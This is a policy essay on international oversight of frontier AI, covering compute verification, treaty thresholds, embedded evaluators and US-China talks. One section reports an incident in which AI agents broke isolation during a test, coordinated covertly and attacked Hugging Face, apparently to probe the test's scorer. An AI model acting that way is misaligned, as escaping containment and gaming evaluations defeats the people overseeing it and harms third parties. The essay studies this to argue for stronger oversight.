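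The two definitions of frontier AI therefore suit different dangers. A relative definition is adequate for flaws that defenders can repair in a few months, provided that the body acts quickly and the repairs are finished before the model falls outside the body's mandate. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon may remain dangerous long after it has become ordinary. A body responsible for that danger would need authority over much smaller models and many more developers, or would have to rely on controls outside AI, on laboratories and materials.

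## Could an international inspector check frontier development?

A body that wants to act in the months before a dangerous ability spreads has to know what the leading developers are doing, and it can't rely only on what they choose to tell it. Governments need this information too, because none is likely to restrain its own companies unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns of an arms race as major powers come to see frontier AI as a matter of national security.

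Supporters of a frontier body think frontier development is unusually easy to verify, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment that outsiders can count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, repeats a common description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A government can detect a large data centre by its heat and its demand for electricity. It can exclude a developer by withholding chips, which come from a short supply chain. It can also estimate how much computation a site can perform. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. An inspector who counted 100,000 of them could calculate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a month.

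### What an inspector could see at each stage

| Stage | What an inspector could check | Likely inspector | What the check could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | How many advanced chips a factory makes, who buys them and where they go | Customs and export authorities, with a shared registry | Customers' plans, including military ones |
| Data centre | Location, power use and number of chips | Intelligence agencies from a distance, treaty inspectors on site | Physical weaknesses and secret government work |
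| Training run | How much computation a developer uses | Cloud companies that report to a regulator, or monitoring devices | Training methods and business plans |
| Model testing | Whether a model has dangerous abilities | National safety institutes | The model's parameters, and ways to cause harm |
| Internal use | What the developer's own AI agents can reach, and how it contains them | Evaluators who work inside the company | Unpublished research and staff messages |
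| Release | Whether the developer ran the required tests, and who gets the model | National regulators | Weaknesses in the model's safeguards |

Governments could begin soonest by checking hardware. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible source of evidence, followed by remote sensing, site visits and devices built into chips. Customs officers already record what crosses a border. Built-in devices need more research and might require owners to modify or replace existing chips.

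In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different check on chips. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training new ones. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few chip factories. They would still have to find the training chips already in use, such as those at the Stargate site in Texas, where Holliday says OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model.

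Finding a data centre is easier than learning what its computers are doing. One site might be training a frontier model while another, using the same amount of electricity, answers customers' questions. Inspectors on site could check the chips against a registry and examine records of their use. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, can carry out a challenge inspection when one state suspects another of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar right for AI would let inspectors visit a site that a government had not declared, although a government doing military work there would have reason to object.

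To check the training run itself, a regulator could require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must, and report how much computation each one uses. This check is weaker when a developer owns its computers. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself.

A government could get better evidence from monitoring equipment that both sides trust. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and set up a separate data centre that the parties verify together. Computers in the separate centre could process sensitive records and give an inspector an answer without revealing the records.

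Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, is less confident. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to reliably confirm a Chinese halt does not exist today. Both views can be right, because an agreement reached during an emergency would have to rely on the older methods, while one that governments had spent several years preparing might have better ones.

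#### Testing the model

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they use it as a customer would and see only its answers. With white-box access, they can examine its parameters and retrain it, which reveals more but also gives them the parameters a thief would want. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that private firms run routine tests and public evaluators with security clearances run those that concern critical risks. National institutes might then get the deepest access only to models from their own country. In that case, an international inspector would have to accept the home institute's results or work with less information.

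Test results are also harder to interpret than a count of chips. Scholefield and colleagues summarise Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to guide a beginner through making a weapon.

Righetti suggests that researchers first work out what evidence would persuade officials to stop a project, then design tests that could produce it. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. An international body would need clear results even more than a national one, because a government could use any ambiguity to defend its own company.

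#### Checking a release

A release is the easiest step to observe, and the American government already intervenes in it. An executive order of June 2026 asked a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intends to keep the system secret. Export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length, with classified methods of assessment. An international body could do the same, so that companies knew when a review applied without learning how to pass it. Foreign governments would still have to trust the results without seeing how they were reached.

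The need for trusted evidence became clear on 12 June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. In response, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone for 18 days. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it remains unclear whether any third party had validated the security claims behind the order. He wants a permanent American review agency and a path towards mutual recognition between the United States and its allies. This arrangement would help a government in Europe or Japan more than an American decision it could not examine.

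### What the narrower object makes easier

An inspector responsible for AI as a whole could use very few of these methods. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that people reach AI through search engines, web browsers, app stores and voice assistants, or find it built into them. A program that ranks job applicants may run on an ordinary office computer. An inspector who found it would still need the employer's records to tell whether it discriminated, and might have to repeat the work at every company that used it.

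Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model for AI governance than nuclear arms control, because nuclear technology began behind locked doors while AI is already part of daily life. That is true of AI as a whole, but developers also train frontier models behind locked doors, and much of what they do with a new model before its release happens there too.

Narrowing governance to frontier AI therefore helps inspectors most with chip supply, data centres and training runs, where it gives them something physical to count. It helps less with model testing and internal use. At those stages, it cuts the number of organisations to inspect from everyone who builds or uses AI to perhaps a dozen, but inspectors still have to judge software and need the developer's cooperation to see it. After release, most of the advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's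 parameters.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cyberattack abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attackers seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

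The incident supports close oversight of a few developers. The danger arose inside one company, before release, so rules on customers or particular uses of AI would not have covered it. Someone with access to the test records might have noticed the message board while the agents were using it.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An international body that relied on reports from developers could not have identified the source any earlier. To do so, it would have needed its own access to the records, or a fast way to compare a victim's evidence with what each developer was running that week.

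But the incident also counts against a body that mainly measures training. A compute threshold might have brought the model under a treaty, but an inspector could not have learned from the size of its training run how well OpenAI isolated its agents. Satellites would not have helped, because a data centre looks the same from above whether its agents are taking a test or attacking another company. Inference-only chips would not have been enough by themselves, since agents need only hardware that can run a model. Holliday suggests that such chips could accept only approved models. Evaluators would then need some exempt chips to test unapproved models, which are the ones most likely to surprise them.

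The attack also raises a difficulty for model testing. To learn whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, evaluators have to let it attempt them, so a treaty that required more such tests would give models more chances to escape. Inspectors would have to check how well the test was isolated as well as its result. The international body that Hinton, Bengio and the other scientists proposed in October 2026 would have a similar task.

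### A treaty that relies on national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only with close supervision. They leave the figure to national AI safety institutes, which would also decide how to count compute, revise the threshold as the technology changed and add other measures if they wanted.

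The thresholds in the earlier proposals they review vary considerably. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI all suggest thresholds at or below the European one. The last column below uses the same assumptions about the H100 as before.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Who proposes or uses it | H100 chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
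| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10^23 | Bilge | 100 |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | PauseAI, European Union | 10,000 |
| 10^26 | California | 100,000 |

A building that holds 100,000 chips is easy to spot, but a single chip fits in an office, and inspectors could not visit every office. A lower compute threshold would cover more of the small models that better methods might make dangerous. However, it would also extend inspection beyond the few developers and large sites that made frontier AI seem easy to inspect. Because a given ability needs less compute every year, a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover that ability, and inspection would become harder.

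The threshold would need frequent revision, so somebody must be able to change it quickly. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the task to technical institutes, which should be faster than diplomats. Nuclear law offers a precedent for keeping such details out of a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that each country settled the specifics of inspection with the IAEA, separately from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

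Above the threshold, institutes or other public bodies would test a model at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. The developer would have to convince them that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. The institutes could demand a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies hazards and gives evidence that it has kept the risks below a set level. If they were not satisfied, the government would have to ensure that development paused.

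Accredited private auditors could examine the company's security and management, including how it assesses risks and whether its staff take safety seriously. IAEA staff already do something similar at nuclear facilities, where they read documents and interview employees about their attitudes, their understanding of risk and how managers divide resources. Such an audit could reveal careless testing practices that counting chips would not.

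The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues also would not exempt an international research laboratory, though several other proposals would let one build models more powerful than anyone else may build. States would monitor hardware sales, require cloud companies to report their customers' use of computation, and permit routine or challenge inspections.

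Very little of this verification requires a central body. National institutes would test the models and recognise each other's results, and governments would enforce the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues say only that it "may be beneficial" for an international institution to carry out inspections, because its involvement could reduce suspicion between states. Verification is therefore a stronger argument for cooperation on frontier AI than for a single organisation.

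The American and British institutes showed that such a network can work between allies when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty would work only if both the United States and China joined. China had no official national institute when they wrote, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

Late in 2026, China and the United States still had gaps in their oversight of AI, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Several Chinese agencies shared responsibility for oversight, and some lacked enough technical skill. Many of China's best experts worked at private institutes that could not demand access to companies' leading models. The main American testing centre had a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its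 British counterpart, although American developers had released 59 notable models in the previous year and British developers only one.

Even if national agencies were better funded, China would have to trust an American agency's judgement of American companies, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese agency's judgement of Chinese companies. An international inspectorate therefore has a clearer purpose between these two countries than between the United States and Britain.

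### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies and independent evaluators have begun a domestic form of inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Regroup Playbook has since reported that frontier companies have started giving independent evaluators the same level of access as staff.

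Amodei now wants legislation to include these embedded evaluators. His second essay, published on 30 November, set out five principles for AI law, according to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would share sensitive findings with independent evaluators or regulators. The government could block internal use as well as commercial release. These rules would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

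*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would also place independent examiners in the companies, modeled on federal supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants. It compares them with the Pentagon employees who watch production in weapons factories. An examiner who is there every day can learn which safety rules the staff ignore when they are busy, something a visitor with a checklist would probably miss.

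The independence of such evaluators is disputed. HotAir, an opinion site hostile to Amodei, argues that Anthropic and much of the AI safety field share funders and personal ties, and that his proposals would therefore give his own associates power over his competitors. Even readers who doubt the accusation may want to know who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluators. Regroup Playbook points out that evaluators also lack a globally recognised benchmark. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* adds that it is unclear which American agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep their commitments.

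Embedded evaluators can see daily work, internal messages and unreleased models, but under the present promises they can do so only with the company's permission. Treaty inspectors would probably see much less, but their access would rest on an agreement between states, and they would report to governments other than the developer's own. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an evaluator invited by OpenAI, even an honest one. A treaty could combine the two approaches by giving an international body the right to question embedded evaluators and check samples of their records, although a developer would worry about its secrets leaking and its government might refuse.

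Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think the obstacles are manageable. They argue that states can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. This claim is broader than one about chips because it covers what companies do with a finished model. It also combines tasks for different people. A company can report on itself and an auditor can examine its procedures, but a rival government needs evidence it has some reason to trust.

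In the companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, each country needs to be fairly sure that the other will hold back. Suppose that a state values mutual restraint at 3, racing while its rival holds back at 2, both racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. The state should hold back only if p is greater than one half.

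If a state regards holding back alone as a disaster worth −10, the required probability rises to about 92 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same inspection system might satisfy one government and not another. Inspectors can miss some violations as long as they make compliance likely enough that a state will risk holding back, but a state that fears a decisive loss will ask for far more evidence.

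The United States and China have not yet asked inspectors to check frontier development. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither the dialogue nor the channel has a verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Both governments would also have to obtain information about incidents before they could share it. No American federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and Delo reports that the leading companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need.

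## Are fewer parties easier to bind?

A strict agreement on frontier AI could begin without most of the world's governments, though not without the United States and China. Supporters of a central body consider this one of the main advantages of governing only frontier AI. They can point to trade figures, found by Cihon and colleagues, which suggest that small groups agree faster. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs under the GATT, the forerunner of the WTO. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent.

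The later talks had six to seven times as many parties and lasted about eleven times as long. They may have taken longer partly because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of countries. Nineteen countries form 171 pairs, and 125 form 7,750. Each government has to check that a deal between two others does not harm it, even though no government bargains separately with every other one.

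Comparing two rounds can't prove that the number of parties caused the delay, because the agenda grew too. The negotiators of 1947 dealt mostly with tariffs on goods, while those of the Uruguay Round also had to settle rules on services, farm subsidies and intellectual property, and also created the WTO. Governments also tend to give up the easiest tariffs first, so later negotiators faced the ones that somebody badly wanted to keep. Cihon and colleagues give both causes, writing that talks become more onerous "with higher participation and stakes".

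A treaty on frontier AI would have fewer parties and a shorter agenda than the Uruguay Round, and both should help. But the stakes would be higher for the governments that matter most, and we can't tell from the trade figures how much of the advantage those higher stakes would cancel.

### Who would have to agree

How many governments an agreement needs depends on what it asks of them.

| Group | Examples | What an agreement would need from them |
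|---|---|---|
| States that host leading developers | The United States and China; on a wider count, also France and Saudi Arabia | Supervision of the developers and access for inspectors |
| Chip-making states | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Records of sales, and perhaps a refusal to sell to some buyers |
| States that host data centres for foreign companies | Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil | Declarations of large sites and their customers |
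| States that only bear the risk | Most of the world | Nothing at the start; later, reports of incidents and common rules for their markets |

An agreement that only supervised the leading developers could start with two governments. One that also controlled chips would need perhaps a dozen, still closer to the 19 parties of 1947 than to the 125 of the Uruguay Round. One of them would be Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. It would be difficult to include because it is not a member of the United Nations and China claims it as its own territory.

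A powerful supplier can reduce the number of governments that have to agree. On 16 November 2026 the American government tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The United States did not need the agreement of any of these five countries. On 20 November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build any data centres abroad.

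This method avoids five negotiations but complicates the one with China, whose commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. It also works only while American chips are hard to replace, and Trump said at the same press conference that "China makes chips too."

### A veto for the states with most to lose

Reducing the number of parties helps only if those that remain are about as willing as those left out. Suppose an agreement needs the consent of n governments, and each accepts with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all accept is p^n. If each government is 95 per cent likely to accept, the chance that all accept is about 38 per cent for nineteen governments and close to zero for 125. But if only two governments have to agree and each is 50 per cent likely to accept, the chance is 25 per cent, which is lower than for the nineteen.

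The numbers are invented, and real governments watch each other before they decide. Even so, the states that remain when a treaty covers only frontier AI are the ones with a lead to protect, so narrowing lowers p as well as n. It also gives each of them an effective veto. A treaty on frontier training could hardly work if the United States or China refused to join, whereas a treaty on AI in medicine could do without almost any single country. In 2019 an American refusal was enough to stop a proposed panel that would only have assessed the technology.

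A short agenda also leaves governments less to exchange. Developing countries accepted the intellectual property rules of the Uruguay Round partly because the same package promised them better access to markets for textiles and farm goods. In a treaty confined to frontier AI, each side can offer little except its own restraint.

The United States and China have so far handled this by discussing AI together with other issues. Their meetings in May and September 2026 also produced a framework for tariff cuts worth $30 billion and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At the time of their third meeting, in November, a consultant told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. A government that wants to sell soybeans may make concessions on AI in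 return, but it may also find that a soybean deal is enough to make a summit look successful without any agreement on AI.

### Koonin's case against regulating development

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, thinks that the development of frontier AI is harder to regulate than the use of AI, however few companies are involved (*Regulating AI Development*, Hoover Institution working paper, 2026). Governments can regulate use in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing, and many already do, because each can act within its own borders, but no government can decide alone what the world's most capable models will be able to do.

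AI as a whole involves nearly every state, but most of them can write useful rules without anyone else's consent. The few states involved in frontier AI are harder to bind, because each needs its rivals to hold back too. Koonin gives three reasons why those rivals probably will not.

#### Verification

Koonin ranks dangerous technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, because they need large plants and rare materials. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a company that makes DNA to order can recognise a dangerous sequence, trials need animal or human subjects, and a state that vaccinates its own people before an attack leaves traces. Koonin considers AI the hardest. He argues that an outsider can't distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers from weather forecasting, and that anyone can copy the finished model in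 seconds.

His example is smaller than the runs a frontier body would mainly watch, and nobody could carry out one of those in the bedroom he describes as a possible laboratory. The argument is therefore strong against a body that has to find every dangerous model and weaker against one that supervises the largest developers. But it gets stronger as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models.

#### Self-interest

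Koonin argues that states sign agreements and then abandon them when the costs become visible, citing the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements. He expects AI to be worse, because a country that holds back may lose military strength as well as income, and the temptation to cheat will grow as AI becomes more decisive in war. He also expects an agreement to restrain open democracies more than the closed states that cause the most concern, because outsiders could see whether a democracy was complying but would have to take a closed state's word for it.

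The climate comparison fits a small group less well. Among nearly two hundred states, one that cheats on emissions can hope that the others will keep complying. If only two states matter, each knows that the other will stop complying as soon as it discovers a violation, which gives both a reason to comply. But this works only if violations are discovered, so the objection about self-interest is largely the same as the objection about verification.

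#### Beneficial uses

When most countries gave up nuclear weapons, their citizens lost little that they wanted. Restraint in AI could delay cancer diagnostics, new drugs, better harvests and weather forecasts, and Koonin thinks that doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers would eventually persuade any government to drop it. He doubts that public anger at AI in the United States would help sustain restraint, because people object to the energy AI consumes and to its use in hiring or policing, not to American leadership in developing it.

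This is a good argument against a long halt. It is weaker against a body that tests new models and sometimes delays one by a few months, since hospitals and farms could keep using the models they already had.

Koonin still favours narrow international agreements on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI used to design biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. In each case the harm is grave and few people have a legitimate use to defend. His model is the international effort to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Cihon and colleagues had likewise suggested in 2020 that a central body might cover only certain high-risk applications.

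Koonin's own account of verification creates a difficulty here. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen does so on ordinary computers, and inspectors would find this no easier to detect than the training of a model. Screening works because it checks what a laboratory orders, so it would be a biological control that helped with AI only incidentally. Koonin also wants the United States to stay at the frontier because he thinks it matters a great deal who leads. That advice assumes the frontier is hard to reach, which fits poorly with the bedroom laboratory.

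Niall Ferguson, a historian at the same institution, draws a different conclusion from similar premises. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. According to Koonin, Ferguson still wants the United States and China to reach a rapid détente built on limits for AI.

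### The states that called for an institution

In September 2026 a group of governments that included neither superpower asked for roughly the kind of body that Koonin thinks cannot work. In the Finnish and Norwegian call, which the President of Finland published on 21 September, they asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". They said the institution should be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

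The verbs "enable" and "convene" are cautious. An institution could enable verification by approving the methods of national institutes, without having its own inspectors, and it could convene states for a meeting that decides nothing. The call includes no thresholds, but because it refers to capability rather than computing power, the institution could in principle deal with a small model that had become dangerous.

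Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call at its launch, representing 20 states and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

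Most of the original signatories belong to the group that only bears the risk. Exceptions include the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest chips, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which host data centres. Together the signatories could fund and staff a new institution and support it with votes in the General Assembly, but they couldn't get its inspectors access to any leading American or Chinese developer.

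Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. That would need no agreement between governments, but it would do little about a Chinese developer with no staff or customers in either place.

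#### The Paris text

France chose a separate text. President Macron had pressed for stronger controls at the UN in September, and on 9 November he gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers for a remote meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and ways of shutting their systems down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

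US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but according to Arab48 their countries did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accepted an international text that their own government had not. Companies may be easier to persuade than their home governments, at least while the terms are voluntary, although Google and Meta did not sign either.

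Britain plans to raise the subject when it leads the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that common rules may be hard to agree on even among governments that favour cooperation.

### Two presidents and six companies

The talks between the United States and China involve only two parties, but they are not limited to frontier AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the statements each government published in September. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". The two names differ little in meaning, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Both statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither confines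 it to frontier models. Official talks had resumed only in May, after a break that began in 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent described more definite aims. The two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

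Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained what counts as involvement, so the term also covers an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds.

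Surprisingly, the first matter on which the two presidents reportedly agreed was military AI, which designers of frontier bodies usually leave for later because they expect the most resistance from governments there. It is also close to the top of Koonin's list. Both countries may have been able to make a promise about how armies use AI because it doesn't require either of them to slow its developers.

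The day after the meeting Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ found no details of what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change, because two months earlier Trump had told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He still opposes what he calls "globalist regulation", so he seems to object less to a limit on AI than to other countries having a say in it. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

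#### The White House accord

At home, Trump has preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking or help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. An outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and a committee of independent directors reads the audits and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

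The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The task force has since met the six companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

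Six companies and one government made this agreement without a treaty conference, and it covers activities inside the companies that would be hard to regulate through most treaties. But its terms are about as weak as an agreement's can be, so the group's speed can't be credited to its small size alone.

### Whether so few parties need a permanent organisation

If two governments and half a dozen companies hold most of the power over frontier AI, they could perhaps coordinate through calls and occasional summits. A permanent organisation needs a charter, a budget and staff, and its founders may take years to agree on a location. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a lighter approach, in which the American government would use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Countries with national AI institutes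 would develop similar guidelines and technical methods together. If governments later wanted a treaty, part of the work would already be done.

The companies might also set up their own body. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed one modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The leading developers would fund it and voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. An article in Tech Policy Press objected that the companies would control the testing of their own models.

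The Cold War suggests that even two parties need a permanent joint commission. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about compliance with their first treaties limiting nuclear arms. Each side sent its own officials, and the commission had no authority over either. An AI agreement would probably raise more such questions than those treaties did, because someone would have to decide how to count computation, when a test result was alarming, and whether last year's threshold still made sense. A similar commission could settle these questions without becoming a central body.

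Summits are also a fragile basis for restraint because they depend on who is in office. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, the two countries would never have a problem. Trump's term ends in January 2029. A permanent office can keep records and working methods when leaders change, although it can't make a new president want the agreement.

A commission with two members would do nothing for the states that only bear the risk. If an American model damaged hospitals in Kenya, the Kenyan government would have no right to see the incident report and no vote on what happened next. The strongest reason for an international organisation may therefore be the interests of countries whose consent is not needed, but the two states that must consent could see those interests as a reason to avoid creating one.

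### Making the unwilling comply

Governments outside the two superpowers have some leverage, because they buy AI and some of them supply what developers need. Two proposals would use that trade to bring in countries or companies that refuse to join.

#### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation met an agreed minimum standard. National regulators would deal with the companies. States with leading developers should find this less worrying than foreign inspections, because fewer outsiders would see the technology. A poorer country could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

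Members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling specialised chips to those countries.

Trade sanctions are usually weakened because each country wants the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. States normally have to coordinate before they can enforce rules together. Under this proposal, enforcement would be the default, and they would have to coordinate to end it.

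The mechanism should work well against a small country. But if the United States ignored the import ban, the other members would have to choose between overlooking the violation and cutting themselves off from American AI. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and add members later, and that its existence might help a larger negotiation, because reluctant states would know the others could go ahead without them. They wanted governments to settle the structure within six months of a global summit. None of the four summits since has produced such an organisation.

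The proposal could also reach well beyond frontier AI. Trager and colleagues focus on frontier AI but say their approach "could be applied more broadly", and they hope it would reduce harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety. They define civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Even if the standards covered only frontier models, the import ban would affect cars, software, medicines and any other product that such a model had helped to make. Few governments would have to sign at first, but many importers would have to prove where their AI came from, because customs officers can't tell which model wrote the code in a product such as a washing machine.

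#### Conditions on companies

LaForge and Orr, in the October 2026 commentary that PYMNTS summarises, would put the pressure directly on companies. They want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union to make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-deployment safety tests. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and agree on limits for frontier development in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027. LaForge and Orr hope this would eventually encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

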